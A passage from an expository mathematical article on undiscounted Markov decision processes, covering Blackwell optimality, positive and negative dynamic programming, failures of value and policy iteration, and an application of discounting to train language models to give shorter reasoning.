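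But the threshold can be extremely close to 1. In an example from Allamigeon and colleagues, an agent can stay at the start and earn 0, or lose 1 to attempt a climb. With ten states, a climb succeeds if the agent moves up nine times in a row, with a 1/10 chance each time, and any failure sends it back to the start. At the top it earns 1 per step for ever. Reaching the top takes a billion attempts on average, so trying is worthwhile only if the discount factor is above about 1 − 10⁻⁹. An agent with a discount factor of 0.999999 would stay at the start for ever, earning an average of 0 per step instead of 1.

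Each further state in this process brings the threshold ten times closer to 1. The general bound for the same numbers allows the threshold to come within about 5 × 10⁻¹³ of 1. The bound and the worst known case therefore still differ, although both contain the factor M^(n−1).

That factor comes from randomness. Without randomness, the best lower and upper bounds on how fast the gap can shrink are further apart, but Allamigeon and colleagues construct processes in which the gap still shrinks faster than any inverse power of the number of states. Deterministic processes are much easier if only average reward matters. Uri Zwick and Mike Paterson showed in 1996 that it is then enough for 1/(1 − γ) to exceed 8Wn³.

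A threshold so close to 1 slows many standard algorithms, which need a number of rounds roughly proportional to 1/(1 − γ), or about a billion for the ten-state climb. Linear programming avoids this because its running time depends on the number of digits needed to write the discount factor. Grand-Clément and Petrik used this to show that even their cautious bound yields an algorithm that finds Blackwell optimal policies in time polynomial in the size of the problem's description. The worst cases may also be atypical. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) uses the Blackwell threshold in a smoothed analysis, which measures running time after small random changes to the input.

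### Training language models to reason briefly

Blackwell optimality is also useful when every total is finite and the only problem is too many ties. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that write out their reasoning before answering. In training, such a model receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so without discounting, a correct answer after 2,000 tokens (small units of text) earns the same total reward as one after 200.

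Let p be a policy's chance of answering correctly and L the average number of tokens it uses when it succeeds. If the length of an answer is capped, the policy's expected discounted reward is approximately

p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)),

with an error proportional to (1 − γ)². As γ approaches 1, accuracy dominates, and length matters only between equally accurate policies. Ayoub and colleagues prove that every Blackwell optimal policy has the highest attainable accuracy and, among the policies that share it, the shortest correct answers. They also prove that such a policy exists if the model can choose among only finitely many policies. This covers a trained model that always outputs its most probable next token.

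If the discount factor γ is too low, the model will trade accuracy for brevity. For example, a method that is right 90% of the time after 100 tokens scores higher than one that is always right after 200 tokens unless γ exceeds about 0.99895.

Ayoub and colleagues discounted only the reward for correctness, and counted only the reasoning tokens when discounting. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, because models sometimes left out required formatting or dropped zeros from long numbers. They also penalised the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself, because it could otherwise learn to stop early and lose the ability to reason.

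On GSM8K, discounting shortened the responses of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, from 218 tokens to 170 on average, while its accuracy stayed at 91.1%. Llama 3 8B's responses became 13% shorter, and its accuracy rose from 80.9% to 81.1%. Results on harder problems were more mixed. Phi-4's responses to a set of olympiad problems became a third shorter, but its accuracy fell from 36.9% to 35.7%. On problems from a 2023 American mathematics competition, its responses became 37% shorter and its accuracy rose from 51% to 61%.

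These experiments support the predicted order of priorities, but Ayoub and colleagues could not use the theory to choose the discount factor. They derive a bound on the threshold that depends on the number of states. Every possible sequence of tokens is a separate state, so the bound is far too close to 1 to be useful. Instead, they lowered γ until accuracy on the training problems began to fall, and kept the value that gave the shortest responses without reducing accuracy. In a separate test with a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, lowering γ further kept shortening the responses but could also reduce accuracy.

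## Non-negative rewards: positive dynamic programming

An agent whose rewards are never negative can use their plain sum instead of averaging the running totals or letting the discount factor rise to 1. Its running total never falls, so every stream has a total, though possibly an infinite one. The study of such problems is called positive dynamic programming.

Many problems fit this form even if they aren't stated in terms of rewards. One example is maximising the probability of reaching a goal. If the reward is 1 on arrival and 0 at every other time, the expected total reward equals that probability.

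Non-negative rewards remove two earlier difficulties. Their sum is the same in any order, so adding them in calendar order no longer involves the hidden time preference that Arrow noticed. The expected total is also always the limit of the expected running totals. This was not true for the agent that makes fair gambles until it is 1 ahead, which is certain to finish with 1 although its expected running total is 0 at every date. Infinite totals still tie, so the theory is most informative when the optimal value is finite.

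### The smallest solution of the optimality equation

The optimality equation is the one from the opening section with γ = 1 and with a least upper bound over the actions in place of the maximum, which may not exist when there are infinitely many actions. The equation can have many solutions. Peerzada (2024), in *Positive Dynamic Programming*, reviews Blackwell's 1967 paper of the same name, which identified the optimal value as the smallest non-negative solution.

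The main step of the proof is an inequality. Suppose u is a non-negative function of the state, and for every state s and action a,

u(s) ≥ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) u(s′).

Then no policy has an expected total above u(s) from state s. To see why, follow any policy and apply the inequality at the first step, then at the state the process moves to, and so on. After T steps,

u(s) ≥ expected running total + expected u(current state).

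The last term is non-negative, so u(s) is at least the expected running total for every T, and therefore at least the expected total. Every non-negative solution of the optimality equation satisfies the inequality, so each is at least the optimal value.

The optimal value must also be a solution. Ross (1972), in *Dynamic Programming and Gambling Models*, argues this using value iteration, the method of repeated substitution from the opening section, here starting with zero for every state. After n rounds this gives Vₙ, the best expected total for n steps. Rewards are non-negative, so Vₙ never falls as n grows, and it has a limit. The limit is at most the optimal value, because counting only n steps leaves out only non-negative rewards. It is also at least the optimal value, because any policy's total is the limit of its n-step totals, and none of those exceeds Vₙ. Value iteration from zero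 therefore rises to the optimal value. Letting n grow on both sides of the substitution shows that this limit solves the equation.

According to *A Note on Positive Dynamic Programming*, value iteration still works in models with countably many states when some individual rewards are negative, as long as the optimal value is non-negative.

### Taking a reward or waiting for it

With discounting, value iteration reached the right answer from any bounded guess. Without it, the guess matters, even in a problem with one decision. An agent can take a reward of 1, which ends the process, or wait, which costs nothing and leaves it where it was. The optimality equation is

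V = max(1, V).

Every number from 1 upwards is a solution, and the smallest, 1, is the optimal value. Value iteration starting from 0 reaches 1 after one round and stays there. If it starts from 5, it stays at 5, although no policy can achieve a total reward of 5.

Knowing the right value is still not enough to act well. If V = 1, taking the reward is worth 1, and waiting is worth 0 now plus 1 later. Both actions attain the maximum, so an agent that only checks for the maximum may wait at every step and earn nothing. Lee and Ryu describe this trap of the endlessly postponed reward. Waiting a million steps and then taking the reward is optimal, because delay doesn't reduce the total. A policy is suboptimal only if it leaves some chance of waiting for ever.

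### Conserving and equalizing

The general version of this distinction comes from keeping track of lost value. As in the average-reward equation, let the loss of an action be the amount by which it falls short of the least upper bound in the optimality equation. If the optimal value is finite, then for any policy

V(s) = expected running total + expected losses so far + expected V(current state).

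The first two terms on the right never fall as time passes, so the third never rises, and all three have limits. Rearranging the limits gives

V(s) − expected total = total expected loss + limit of the expected value still to be collected.

Neither term on the right can be negative, so a policy is optimal exactly when both are zero. A policy is conserving if every action it takes attains the maximum, which makes the losses zero. It is equalizing if the expected optimal value still to be collected falls to zero over time. Hordijk (1975), in *Convergent Dynamic Programming*, states the theorem for all problems in which the expected sum of the rewards' absolute values is finite under every policy. Hordijk adapted the terms "conserving" and "equalizing" from Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage, whose 1965 book on gambling characterises optimal strategies. Sudderth (1972), in *On the Dubins and Savage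 Characterization of Optimal Strategies*, calls this characterisation elegant.

In the take-or-wait problem, waiting forever is conserving but not equalizing, because the uncollected value stays at 1. An agent that waits with probability 0.9 at each step and otherwise takes the reward has an expected uncollected value of 0.9ᵀ after T steps. This falls to zero as T grows, so the policy is optimal.

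Blackwell showed that a policy is optimal exactly when its own expected total solves the optimality equation, and Ross gives a short proof. This result can be used to test a policy without knowing the optimal value in advance. If a policy's total is a non-negative solution, it can't be smaller than the optimal value, by the inequality above, and no policy's total can be larger. Waiting for ever fails the test because its total is 0, while max(1, 0) is 1.

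Ross uses the test on a gambler who bets whole dollars at even money, wins each bet with probability p, and wants to reach a target before going broke. If p is at least 1/2, always betting one dollar is optimal. With 5 dollars, a target of 10 and p = 0.55, this timid play succeeds 73% of the time, while staking everything at once succeeds 55% of the time. At p = 0.45, timid play succeeds 27% of the time and staking everything succeeds 45% of the time. Dubins and Savage had already proved, by the same kind of check, that bold play is optimal when p is at most 1/2, where bold play means staking everything or just enough to reach the target, whichever is less.

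### A prize that keeps growing

The take-or-wait problem has many optimal policies, but a slight change leaves it with none. Suppose the prize after n waits is n/(n + 1), so that it starts at 0 and grows to 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Ross credits an equivalent example to Strauch.

The optimal value is 1 however long the agent has already waited, because it can always wait for a prize closer to 1. Taking the prize after n waits earns 1/(n + 1) less than this value, while waiting once more leaves the value unchanged. The only conserving policy is to wait forever, which is not equalizing and earns 0, so no policy is optimal.

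Value iteration converges to the correct optimal value even though no policy attains it. With T steps available, the best plan is to wait T − 1 times and collect (T − 1)/T on the last step. As T grows, these totals rise to 1, but the plans converge to never collecting. The same thing happened in Gale's cake problem, where the best finite plans converged to never eating. With discounting, a best policy exists, but it collects later as the discount factor rises. At 0.99 it is optimal to collect after either 9 or 10 waits, and at 0.9999 after either 99 or 100.

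The practical loss is small, because an agent that takes any prize of at least 0.99 gets within 0.01 of the optimal value, whatever the current prize.

### Three states and a compact set of actions

The growing-prize example needs infinitely many states, one for each number of waits, but Hordijk found an example with three. In the first state, the agent chooses non-negative probabilities a and b, with a + b ≤ 1 and b ≤ √a. It moves to the second state with probability a and to the third with probability b. Otherwise it stays in the first state and receives no reward. The second state gives a reward of 1 and the third gives a reward of 2, and the process ends after either one.

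If the agent uses the same a and b each time, its expected total is the average of 1 and 2, weighted by the chances of the two exits:

(a + 2b)/(a + b).

It would like a to be small relative to b, and the best b for a small a is √a.

| a | b | Expected total | Average number of steps in the first state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.91 | 9.1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1.99 | 99 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 1.999 | 999 |
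| 0 | 0 | 0 | infinite |

The least upper bound is 2, and no choice attains it. When a = 0, the constraint forces b to be 0, so the agent never leaves and earns nothing.

The set of permitted pairs is compact (here, bounded and including its boundary), and the rewards and probabilities vary continuously with the choice. Those conditions normally guarantee a best choice, because a continuous function on a compact set has a maximum. The guarantee fails here because the expected total is discontinuous, dropping from nearly 2 to 0 at the corner where a and b are both 0.

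Each step in the first state loses a in value, so only a = 0 is conserving, and it is not equalizing. Varying the probabilities over time doesn't help. An expected total of 2 would require reaching the third state with certainty, but any chance of going there brings some chance of going to the second. The blackmailer of the opening section, whose optimal value is 1, has the same problem. Demanding u loses u² of that value per round, and the process lasts 1/u rounds on average, so the expected total loss is u. Only a demand of zero would avoid this loss, and it would never collect any money.

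All these agents can postpone their reward for ever without penalty, receiving nothing in the meantime. Hordijk proved that a stationary optimal policy does exist if there are finitely many states, the set of actions is compact, rewards are continuous, every action gives some reward and every policy has a finite total. For positive rewards, this is because the rewards have a positive minimum, so an agent that stayed in the process for ever would collect an infinite total.

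### The blackmailer's shrinking demands

In a different version of the blackmailer's problem, an optimal policy exists but no stationary policy is optimal. In each round, the blackmailer demands an amount u, where 0 < u ≤ 1, and receives it. The victim then breaks off with probability u². A fixed demand of u lasts 1/u² rounds on average, so its expected total is 1/u, which is 10 for a demand of 0.1 and 100 for a demand of 0.01. The total is finite for every fixed demand but has no upper bound across demands, so the optimal value is infinite.

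Shrinking demands attain it. Suppose the blackmailer asks for 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, and so on. The chance that the victim is still paying after T rounds is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9) … (1 − 1/(T + 1)²) = (T + 2)/(2(T + 1)),

which never falls below a half. The expected running total works out at exactly

½ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T),

and this grows without limit. The trick works because halving a demand halves the income but cuts the risk to a quarter.

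The shrinking demands are optimal, but they earn very slowly. After 10,000 rounds they have earned 4.9 on average, against 63 for a fixed demand of 0.01. They pass 100, the fixed demand's expected total over all rounds, only after about 4 × 10⁸⁶ rounds. Under the total-reward criterion, this plan also ties with much better ones. For example, demands that shrink in proportion to 1/t^0.6, where t is the round, also have an infinite expected total, but their running total moves ahead of the first plan's by an ever larger amount, so they rank higher under the overtaking criterion.

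Value iteration from zero correctly rises without limit here. Each round adds 1/(4V) to the current value V once V is at least 1/2, so the best total for T rounds is roughly √(T/2). With 10,000 rounds to go, the best total is about 71 and the best first demand is about 0.007. As the number of rounds grows, the first demand tends to zero, so these finite plans converge to demanding nothing.

If all values are finite and an optimal policy exists, then some stationary policy is also optimal. Blackwell proved this for non-negative rewards in 1970, and Hordijk later proved it for the wider class of problems. The blackmailer example therefore depends on the infinite value, but similar examples don't need infinitely many actions. Ross gives one with only two actions in each state. The agent is on a ladder whose bottom rung pays 1 on each visit. From any rung, it can climb one higher or try to jump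 back to the bottom, and if the jump fails, it never earns anything again. Jumps from higher rungs are safer. If the chance of failure from rung n is 1/(n + 1)², always jumping from rung 9 gives a 1% risk each time and 100 expected visits to the bottom. Jumping from rung 1, then rung 2, and so on gives a 50% chance of never failing, and so an infinite expected total. No stationary policy can achieve this, even with randomisation, because its choices depend only on the current rung and not on how many times the agent has already returned.

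In another of Ross's examples, the expected total is infinite only if the agent randomises. At step n, the agent can cash in for a reward of n or wait until step n + 1. Without randomising, it earns a fixed finite amount, or nothing if it never cashes in. If it instead cashes in with probability 1/(n + 1) at each step n it reaches, its chance of collecting exactly n is 1/(n(n + 1)). This adds 1/(n + 1) to the expected total, and these terms sum to infinity. The agent is certain to cash in eventually and receive a finite amount, but that amount is always less than it could have received by cashing in one step later.

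### What stationary policies can secure

When there are finitely many states and actions, none of this happens, and some stationary policy is optimal. Feinberg, in *Total Reward Criteria*, credits the result to Blackwell and to Nikolai Krylov. The result follows quickly from Blackwell optimality. With non-negative rewards, any policy's discounted value rises to its undiscounted total as the discount factor rises to 1. A Blackwell optimal policy has the highest discounted value at every discount factor close to 1, so in the limit no policy has a higher total. Such a policy also avoids the waiting trap, because taking the reward at once is better than waiting at any discount factor below 1.

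In larger models there may be no optimal policy. Blackwell proved in 1967 that if the starting state is fixed and its optimal value is finite, stationary policies can come as close to that value as one likes. He also proved this for a random starting state if the average optimal value is finite. But his counterexample shows that there may be no single stationary policy that is good from every starting state.

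In it, an agent at level n can cash in for 2ⁿ − 1, which arrives in instalments of 1 per step. Or it can gamble, moving up to level n + 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise losing everything. Gambling k times and then cashing in has an expected total of

(2ⁿ⁺ᵏ − 1)/2ᵏ = 2ⁿ − 1/2ᵏ,

so the optimal value at level n is 2ⁿ. A stationary policy either gambles at every level, and earns nothing, or cashes in at some level. At that level it earns exactly 1 less than the optimal value. No stationary policy therefore comes within, say, 0.9 of the optimal value at every level. A policy that counts steps can do much better. Gambling for the first ten steps and then cashing in comes within 0.001 of the optimal value, whatever the starting level.

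A shortfall of 1 matters less at higher levels, however. A stationary policy that gambles below level 10 and cashes in at level 10 or above earns 1,023 out of 1,024 when it starts at level 10. From every other level it earns at least the same fraction, about 99.9%.

Ornstein (1969), in *On the existence of stationary optimal strategies*, proved that if the states are countable (they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on) and every optimal value is finite, then for any fraction below 1 there is a stationary policy that earns at least that fraction of the optimal value from every state. Feinberg contrasts this with discounted models, where a stationary policy can come within any fixed margin of the optimal value from every state.

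Peerzada outlines Ornstein's proof, which deals with the states one at a time. Ornstein first finds a stationary policy that earns nearly all of the optimal value from the first state. He fixes that policy's actions at the states where it does well and leaves the actions at other states open. This restriction lowers the optimal value of every state by at most a small fraction. He then repeats the step for each remaining state in turn, working in the problem as restricted so far and halving the permitted fraction each time, so that the fractions' sum stays within the chosen limit.

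The theorem doesn't cover states whose optimal value is infinite. Peerzada notes that there isn't always a stationary policy that earns at least, say, a million from every such state, although making a small fixed demand achieves this for the blackmailer.

The theorem can also fail when there are uncountably many states. Ornstein constructed a problem in which an agent can reach a goal with probability arbitrarily close to 1 from every state, but every stationary policy has less than a 50% chance from at least one state. Frid (1970), in *On a problem of D. Blackwell from the theory of dynamic programming*, recovered a weaker version of the theorem for general state spaces. For any probability distribution over starting states, some stationary policy secures the chosen fraction of the optimal value from all starting states except a set with probability zero. Feinberg reports that Manfred Schäl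 and William Sudderth later found a correctable gap in Frid's proof.

Dubins and Sudderth (1975), in *An Example in which Stationary Strategies are not Adequate*, describe a more extreme gambling problem. From every state, there are strategies that reach the goal with probability arbitrarily close to 1, but from at least one state every stationary strategy reaches it with probability 0. The problem must violate one of the technical conditions of Frid's theorem, because otherwise the theorem would give a good stationary policy for a process certain to start in that state.

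## Non-positive rewards: negative dynamic programming

When every reward is zero or negative, every stream again has a total, possibly minus infinity. Strauch (1966), in *Negative dynamic programming*, developed the theory of these problems. No step can increase the total, so the agent does best by reaching or staying in states where it can continue with zero reward. Finding the cheapest route to a destination and keeping a machine from breaking down both fit this form. If a breakdown ends the process with a reward of −1 and every other reward is 0, the expected total is minus the probability that the machine ever breaks down.

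Authors who minimise costs use the opposite names. A cost of 1 is a reward of −1, so Strauch's "negative" problems have positive costs. Yu and Bertsekas (2013) therefore label them (P) in *A Mixed Value and Policy Iteration Method for Stochastic Control*, and warn that the literature on rewards calls them negative.

### Attaining the maximum is enough

The optimality equation is the same as for non-negative rewards. So is the equation that keeps track of lost value, as long as V(s) is finite:

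V(s) = expected running total + expected losses so far + expected V(current state).

A conserving policy, which always attains the maximum, has no losses. The last term is never positive because no total reward can be positive. The expected running total is therefore at least V(s) at every date, and so is its limit, the policy's expected total. No policy can do better than V(s), so the conserving policy is optimal.

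With non-negative rewards, the last term is never negative, so this argument fails. An agent can then preserve all the value without ever collecting it, as in the take-or-wait problem. For example, an agent that wants to reach a goal can keep its best possible chance of success at 100% at every step and still never arrive. An agent that wants to avoid a breakdown does not have this problem, because with non-positive rewards the value still to come is never positive, and postponing it forever does no harm.

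If each state has finitely many actions, even with infinitely many states, some action in each state attains the maximum in the optimality equation, and always choosing that action is a stationary optimal policy. The growing-prize example in the previous section had no optimal policy, even though each state had only two actions. If we replace the prize with a shrinking bill, so that after n waits the agent can either pay 1/(n + 1) or wait again, then waiting forever costs nothing and is optimal.

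Yu and Bertsekas note that if an optimal policy exists from every state, a stationary optimal policy also exists. The first action of an optimal policy must attain the maximum in the optimality equation, so every state has such an action, and a stationary policy that always uses these actions is optimal. Problems with costs therefore have no counterpart to the blackmailer, whose demands had to keep shrinking.

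### Stay for free or pay to leave

For non-negative rewards, the optimal value is the smallest non-negative solution of the optimality equation. Here it is the largest non-positive solution. To see why, take any non-positive solution u and a small margin ε. At step t, let the agent choose an action that comes within ε/2ᵗ of the least upper bound in the equation for u. Over all steps these shortfalls add up to at most ε, so

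u(s) ≤ expected running total + expected u(current state) + ε.

Since u is never positive, the agent's expected total is at least u(s) − ε. This works for every ε > 0, so u(s) is at most V(s). The same argument with u = V shows that a policy within ε of optimal always exists, although its actions may have to depend on the date.

V is harder to compute when it is the largest solution instead of the smallest. With non-negative rewards, V is the smallest non-negative function that satisfies a linear inequality for each state and action, so linear programming can find it in finite problems. With non-positive rewards, V is the largest non-positive function that satisfies at least one of several inequalities at each state, which is not a linear constraint. Yu and Bertsekas point out that these problems have no linear programming formulation in general.

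Bertsekas (2016), in *Regular Policies in Abstract Dynamic Programming*, works through an example with a single decision. The agent can stay where it is for free, or pay b to leave, which ends the process. The optimality equation is

V = max(V, −b).

Every number from −b to 0 solves the equation, and the largest, 0, is the optimal value. Value iteration from 0 stays at 0, which is correct. If it starts from −b or anything lower, it ends at −b.

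Policy iteration can also fail. This method computes the value of the current policy, switches to any action that looks better given those values, and repeats. Suppose it starts with the policy of leaving, which is worth −b. Staying for one step and then leaving is also worth −b, so the method finds no improvement and stops at once, even though staying forever is worth 0.

When rewards are non-positive, a policy's total reward can satisfy the optimality equation even if the policy is not optimal, so the equation is no longer a valid test of optimality, as it was for non-negative rewards. Policy iteration never makes a policy worse here, but it can when rewards are non-negative. In the take-or-wait problem, for example, it can switch from taking the reward to waiting for ever, and then back again.

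The value −b, which is wrong for the original problem, is correct if the agent must eventually leave, because it then incurs the cost b. *Stable Optimal Control and Semicontractive Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2017) studies deterministic problems with costs and a cost-free destination. In these problems, the solution with the highest costs gives the best that an agent can do if it has to reach the destination in finitely many steps.

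The optimal value is very sensitive to the cost of staying. If b is 1 and staying costs 0.001 per step, the optimal value is −1 and the agent should leave at once. If staying is free, the value is 0 and the agent should never leave. With the cost of 0.001, value iteration from 0 falls by 0.001 per round and needs 1,000 rounds, but from any guess of −1 or below it needs only one. Bertsekas notes that value iteration is often much faster when it starts from costs that are too high, for instance in shortest-path problems.

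### A bill that can always come later

In the stay-or-pay problem, value iteration from zero gives the right answer, as it always does for non-negative rewards. With non-positive rewards it can fail. Suppose an agent chooses a whole number n, receives reward 0 for n steps, then −1 once, and 0 from then on. Maitra and Sudderth (1990), in *The Optimal Reward Operator in Negative Dynamic Programming*, use this choice as part of a larger example. Every n gives a total of −1, so the optimal value is −1. But if only the first T steps count, the agent can choose n = T, which puts the −1 after the last step that counts. The best total for every finite horizon is therefore 0, and value iteration converges to 0 instead of −1.

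The discrepancy comes from the order of two operations. Value iteration finds the best n for each horizon and then lets the horizon grow, which gives 0. In the infinite problem, the agent fixes n before the horizon grows, which gives −1. With non-negative rewards, running totals never fall as the horizon grows, so both operations are least upper bounds and their order makes no difference.

The limit of value iteration is 0 at the start and −1 at every state where a bill is on its way. Substituting these values into the right-hand side of the optimality equation gives −1 at the start, so the limit does not solve the equation and is not the optimal value. When the limit does solve the equation, it must be the optimal value, because value iteration from zero never falls below the optimal value and no non-positive solution lies above it.

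### An action that is always a little cheaper

Value iteration can also find the optimal value when no stationary policy comes close to it. Suppose there is one state, and at each step the agent picks a whole number n ≥ 1 and receives a reward of −2⁻ⁿ. Every stationary policy, even a randomised one, has the same negative expected reward at each step, so its expected total reward is −∞. But an agent that picks 11, 12, 13 and so on loses only 1/1,024 in total, and starting from a higher number can make the total loss arbitrarily small. The optimal value is therefore 0, though no policy attains it because every reward is negative.

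With discounting, a stationary policy can be nearly optimal, but the number the agent must pick depends on the discount factor. To keep the total discounted cost below 0.01, the agent has to pick at least 14 every time if the discount factor is 0.99, and at least 20 if it is 0.9999.

The example also works with finite costs. Yu and Bertsekas describe a version, based on one of Strauch's, in which the agent chooses a probability u strictly between 0 and 1 at each step. With probability u it incurs a cost of 1 and the process ends. Otherwise it stays where it is at no cost. If it always chooses the same u, it is certain to incur the cost eventually, so every stationary policy has an expected cost of 1. If it chooses 0.005, then 0.0025, and keeps halving, its chance of ever incurring the cost is below 0.01. Policy iteration doesn't find this improvement, because −1, the value of every stationary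 policy, solves the optimality equation.

For non-negative rewards and countably many states, Ornstein's theorem guaranteed a stationary policy that earns nearly all of every finite optimal value. Feinberg reports that with costs, stationary policies fall short only because of states where the optimal value is zero and no action attains the maximum. Nearly optimal policies can be stationary everywhere else. Each return to a state with a negative value means more expected cost to come, so an agent with a finite expected total can't keep returning there forever. It can keep returning to a state whose value is zero, where even tiny losses add up if they don't shrink.

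### When value iteration from zero succeeds

Value iteration from zero converges to the optimal value if each state has finitely many actions. In each state, some action is then best for infinitely many horizons. Along those horizons the estimates approach their limits, so in the limit the action's value equals the state's value. The limit of value iteration is therefore no higher than the right-hand side of the optimality equation evaluated at that limit. By the argument with the shrinking margins, no function with this property exceeds the optimal value.

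Compactness can replace finiteness. The classical condition, which Bertsekas restates, is that for every state, level and round of value iteration, the set of actions that look at least as good as that level is compact. Value iteration from zero then converges, and a stationary optimal policy exists. The delayed bill violates this condition because, with T steps to go, every delay of T or more looks free, and there are infinitely many such delays. The ever-cheaper action violates it in a similar way, but would satisfy it if the agent could also pick the limiting action, which has zero reward. When rewards are non-negative, a compact set of actions does not guarantee an optimal policy, as Hordijk's three-state example showed.

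Infinite costs can cause value iteration to fail even with three states. In another example from Yu and Bertsekas, an agent can reach safety at a cost of 1, or accept any positive probability u of ruin, which costs 1 per step for ever. Any such risk has an infinite expected cost, so choosing safety is optimal and the value is −1. Over T steps, however, the expected cost of the risk is less than uT, which the agent can bring as close to 0 as it likes by choosing a small u, so the optimal value for every finite horizon is 0. Yu and Bertsekas prove that with finitely many states, this can happen only if some state has an infinite optimal cost.

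### Starting from costs that are too high

Yu and Bertsekas also showed that, in every problem with costs, value iteration converges to the optimal value V if the starting guess U is at least V and at most cV for some number c greater than 1. *Semilinear Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes this as a less known result.

The proof compares value iteration with an arbitrary policy that has a finite total. After T rounds, the estimate is at least the policy's expected total over the first T steps plus the expected value of U at the state reached. As T grows, the policy's expected remaining cost falls to zero. The expected optimal cost from the state reached is no higher than that, and U overstates the optimal cost by at most a factor of c, so the expected value of U also goes to zero. The limit of the estimates is therefore at least the policy's total. This holds for every policy with a finite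 total, so the limit is at least V. It is also at most V, because U is at most V and each round preserves that order.

In the delayed-bill problem, suppose the guess is −5 wherever the bill is still unpaid and 0 afterwards. The first round corrects the guess at the state where the bill is due next, and the second corrects it at the starting state. In the stay-or-pay problem, every multiple of the true cost is 0, so the theorem allows only a guess of 0. In general, the guess must be 0 wherever the true cost is 0, and those states may be hard to find.

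Policy iteration similarly converges if it starts from a policy whose cost is at most a fixed multiple of the optimal cost at every state. In the stay-or-pay problem, the policy of leaving immediately fails this test. In finite problems, algorithms by Veinott and Bruce Miller avoid getting stuck at such a policy by using the sequence of criteria from the discounted expansion. In the stay-or-pay problem, staying for one step and then leaving costs γb instead of b, so it is strictly better than leaving immediately at any discount factor below 1.

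Finite problems also allow a more direct repair. Bertsekas notes that an algorithm can find all the states with zero cost in polynomial time. One way is to start with all the states and repeatedly remove any state where every action either has a cost or might lead to a removed state. Once no more states can be removed, the agent can stay among the remaining ones forever at no cost.

Merging these states into a single destination turns the task into a shortest-path problem. *SSP Weak Conditions* gives the standard assumptions: at least one stationary policy is certain to reach the destination, and every stationary policy that might not reach it has infinite cost from some state. Both hold after the merger if all the optimal costs are finite, because an agent that never reaches the destination keeps incurring costs. Value iteration and policy iteration then work normally. In the stay-or-pay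 problem, the state where the agent can stay at no cost becomes part of the destination, so no decision remains.

### Continuing after infinitely many rounds

In the delayed-bill problem, value iteration gives the right answer if it continues for one more round after infinitely many. Maitra and Sudderth proved more generally that value iteration started from zero always reaches the optimal value if, after each infinite sequence of rounds, it takes the limit and continues from there. Mathematicians call this transfinite iteration and number the rounds with ordinals, which extend the whole numbers past infinity.

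Suppose the agent must choose a new delay after every payment, so that it keeps paying 1 forever and its total cost is infinite from every state. Yu and Bertsekas show that the first infinite series of rounds gives a value of 0 at the state where the agent chooses and −1 everywhere else. The second gives −1 and −2, and each further series subtracts 1 from every value. The values reach minus infinity only after infinitely many such series.

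Some problems need far more rounds than that. In an example by Blackwell, the agent has a set of fractions between 0 and 1, and at each step it must name a member smaller than the last one it named. If it fails, it receives a reward of −1 and the process ends. If the set is {1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …}, the agent can avoid this loss forever. If the set is {1/2, 2/3, 3/4, …}, the agent must eventually run out of smaller fractions, but it can delay this as long as it likes by starting with a large enough one. As in the delayed-bill example, the correct value appears one round after the first infinite series of rounds. If the set contains one sequence increasing to 1/2 and another increasing from there to 1, the agent can choose a second delay when the first runs out, so the calculation needs a second infinite series of rounds.

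With countably many states, the calculation always ends at a countable stage, meaning one with only countably many rounds before it. But Maitra and Sudderth say that for any countable stage, some problem of this kind takes exactly that long. In Blackwell's full example, the starting state determines the set of fractions, and there are uncountably many starting states. The calculation's answer is still wrong for some of them at every countable stage.

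## Rewards of both signs and training at discount factor one

When all rewards have the same sign, every stream has a total, though it may be infinite. When a stream mixes gains and losses, its total is the sum of the gains minus the sum of the losses, provided at least one of these sums is finite. If both are infinite, the total is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. This happens in the stream (1, −1, 1, −1, …), where the running total alternates between 1 and 0. The problem is less obvious when the stream is random, because every possible stream can have a finite total while the expected gains and expected losses are both infinite.

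### The doubling bet

Suppose an agent bets on fair coin flips. It stakes 1 on the first flip, doubles the stake after every loss, and stops at its first win. If it wins on flip n, it has lost 1 + 2 + 4 + … = 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 on the earlier flips and wins 2ⁿ⁻¹ on this one, so it finishes 1 ahead. The agent eventually wins with probability 1, taking two flips on average, so its final total is 1 with probability 1.

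But every flip is fair, so the expected running total is 0 at every date. After ten flips, the agent has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being 1 ahead and a 1 in 1,024 chance of being 1,023 behind, which average to 0. The doubling plan therefore ties with never betting when we compare expected running totals, but is better by 1 when we compare expected final totals.

The problem is that the expected gains and the expected losses are both infinite. The agent reaches flip n with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ and then wins or loses 2ⁿ⁻¹ with equal probability, so each flip adds 1/2 to the expected gains and 1/2 to the expected losses.

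The disagreement can be much larger than 1. If the agent wins each flip with probability 0.45, it is still certain to finish 1 ahead, but its expected running total after T flips is 1 − 1.1ᵀ, which is about −116 after 50 flips and falls without limit as T grows.

Discounting gives the same value as the expected running totals. At any discount factor below 1, the plan on the fair coin is worth exactly 0, so its limit as the discount factor rises to 1 is also 0. Any limit on debt also makes the plan worth 0. An agent that can lose at most 1,023, for example, has to stop after ten losses, which makes its plan an ordinary fair gamble. Imperial College London's *M3F22 Problems 6* (2017) asks mathematics students to explain why the plan is "impossible (or at least suicidal)" in practice. The certain gain of 1 depends on unlimited credit, which is a good reason to trust the expected running totals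 here.

The disagreement can arise even when each reward is small, as it did for the agent that bet 1 at a time until it was 1 ahead.

### Two conditions on gains and losses

Some work avoids the problem by restricting the rewards. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026), for instance, allows only non-negative rewards under the total-reward criterion so that the total is well defined. The General Convergence Condition, the subject of Feinberg's survey, is less restrictive. It requires the expected sum of the positive rewards to be finite from every starting state and under every policy. The expected sum of the negative rewards may still be infinite, so a policy's expected total is either finite or minus infinity.

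The three standard kinds of problem fit under this condition as follows.

- With non-positive rewards, the sum of the positive rewards is zero.
- With non-negative rewards, that sum is the total itself, so the condition holds when every policy has a finite expected total.
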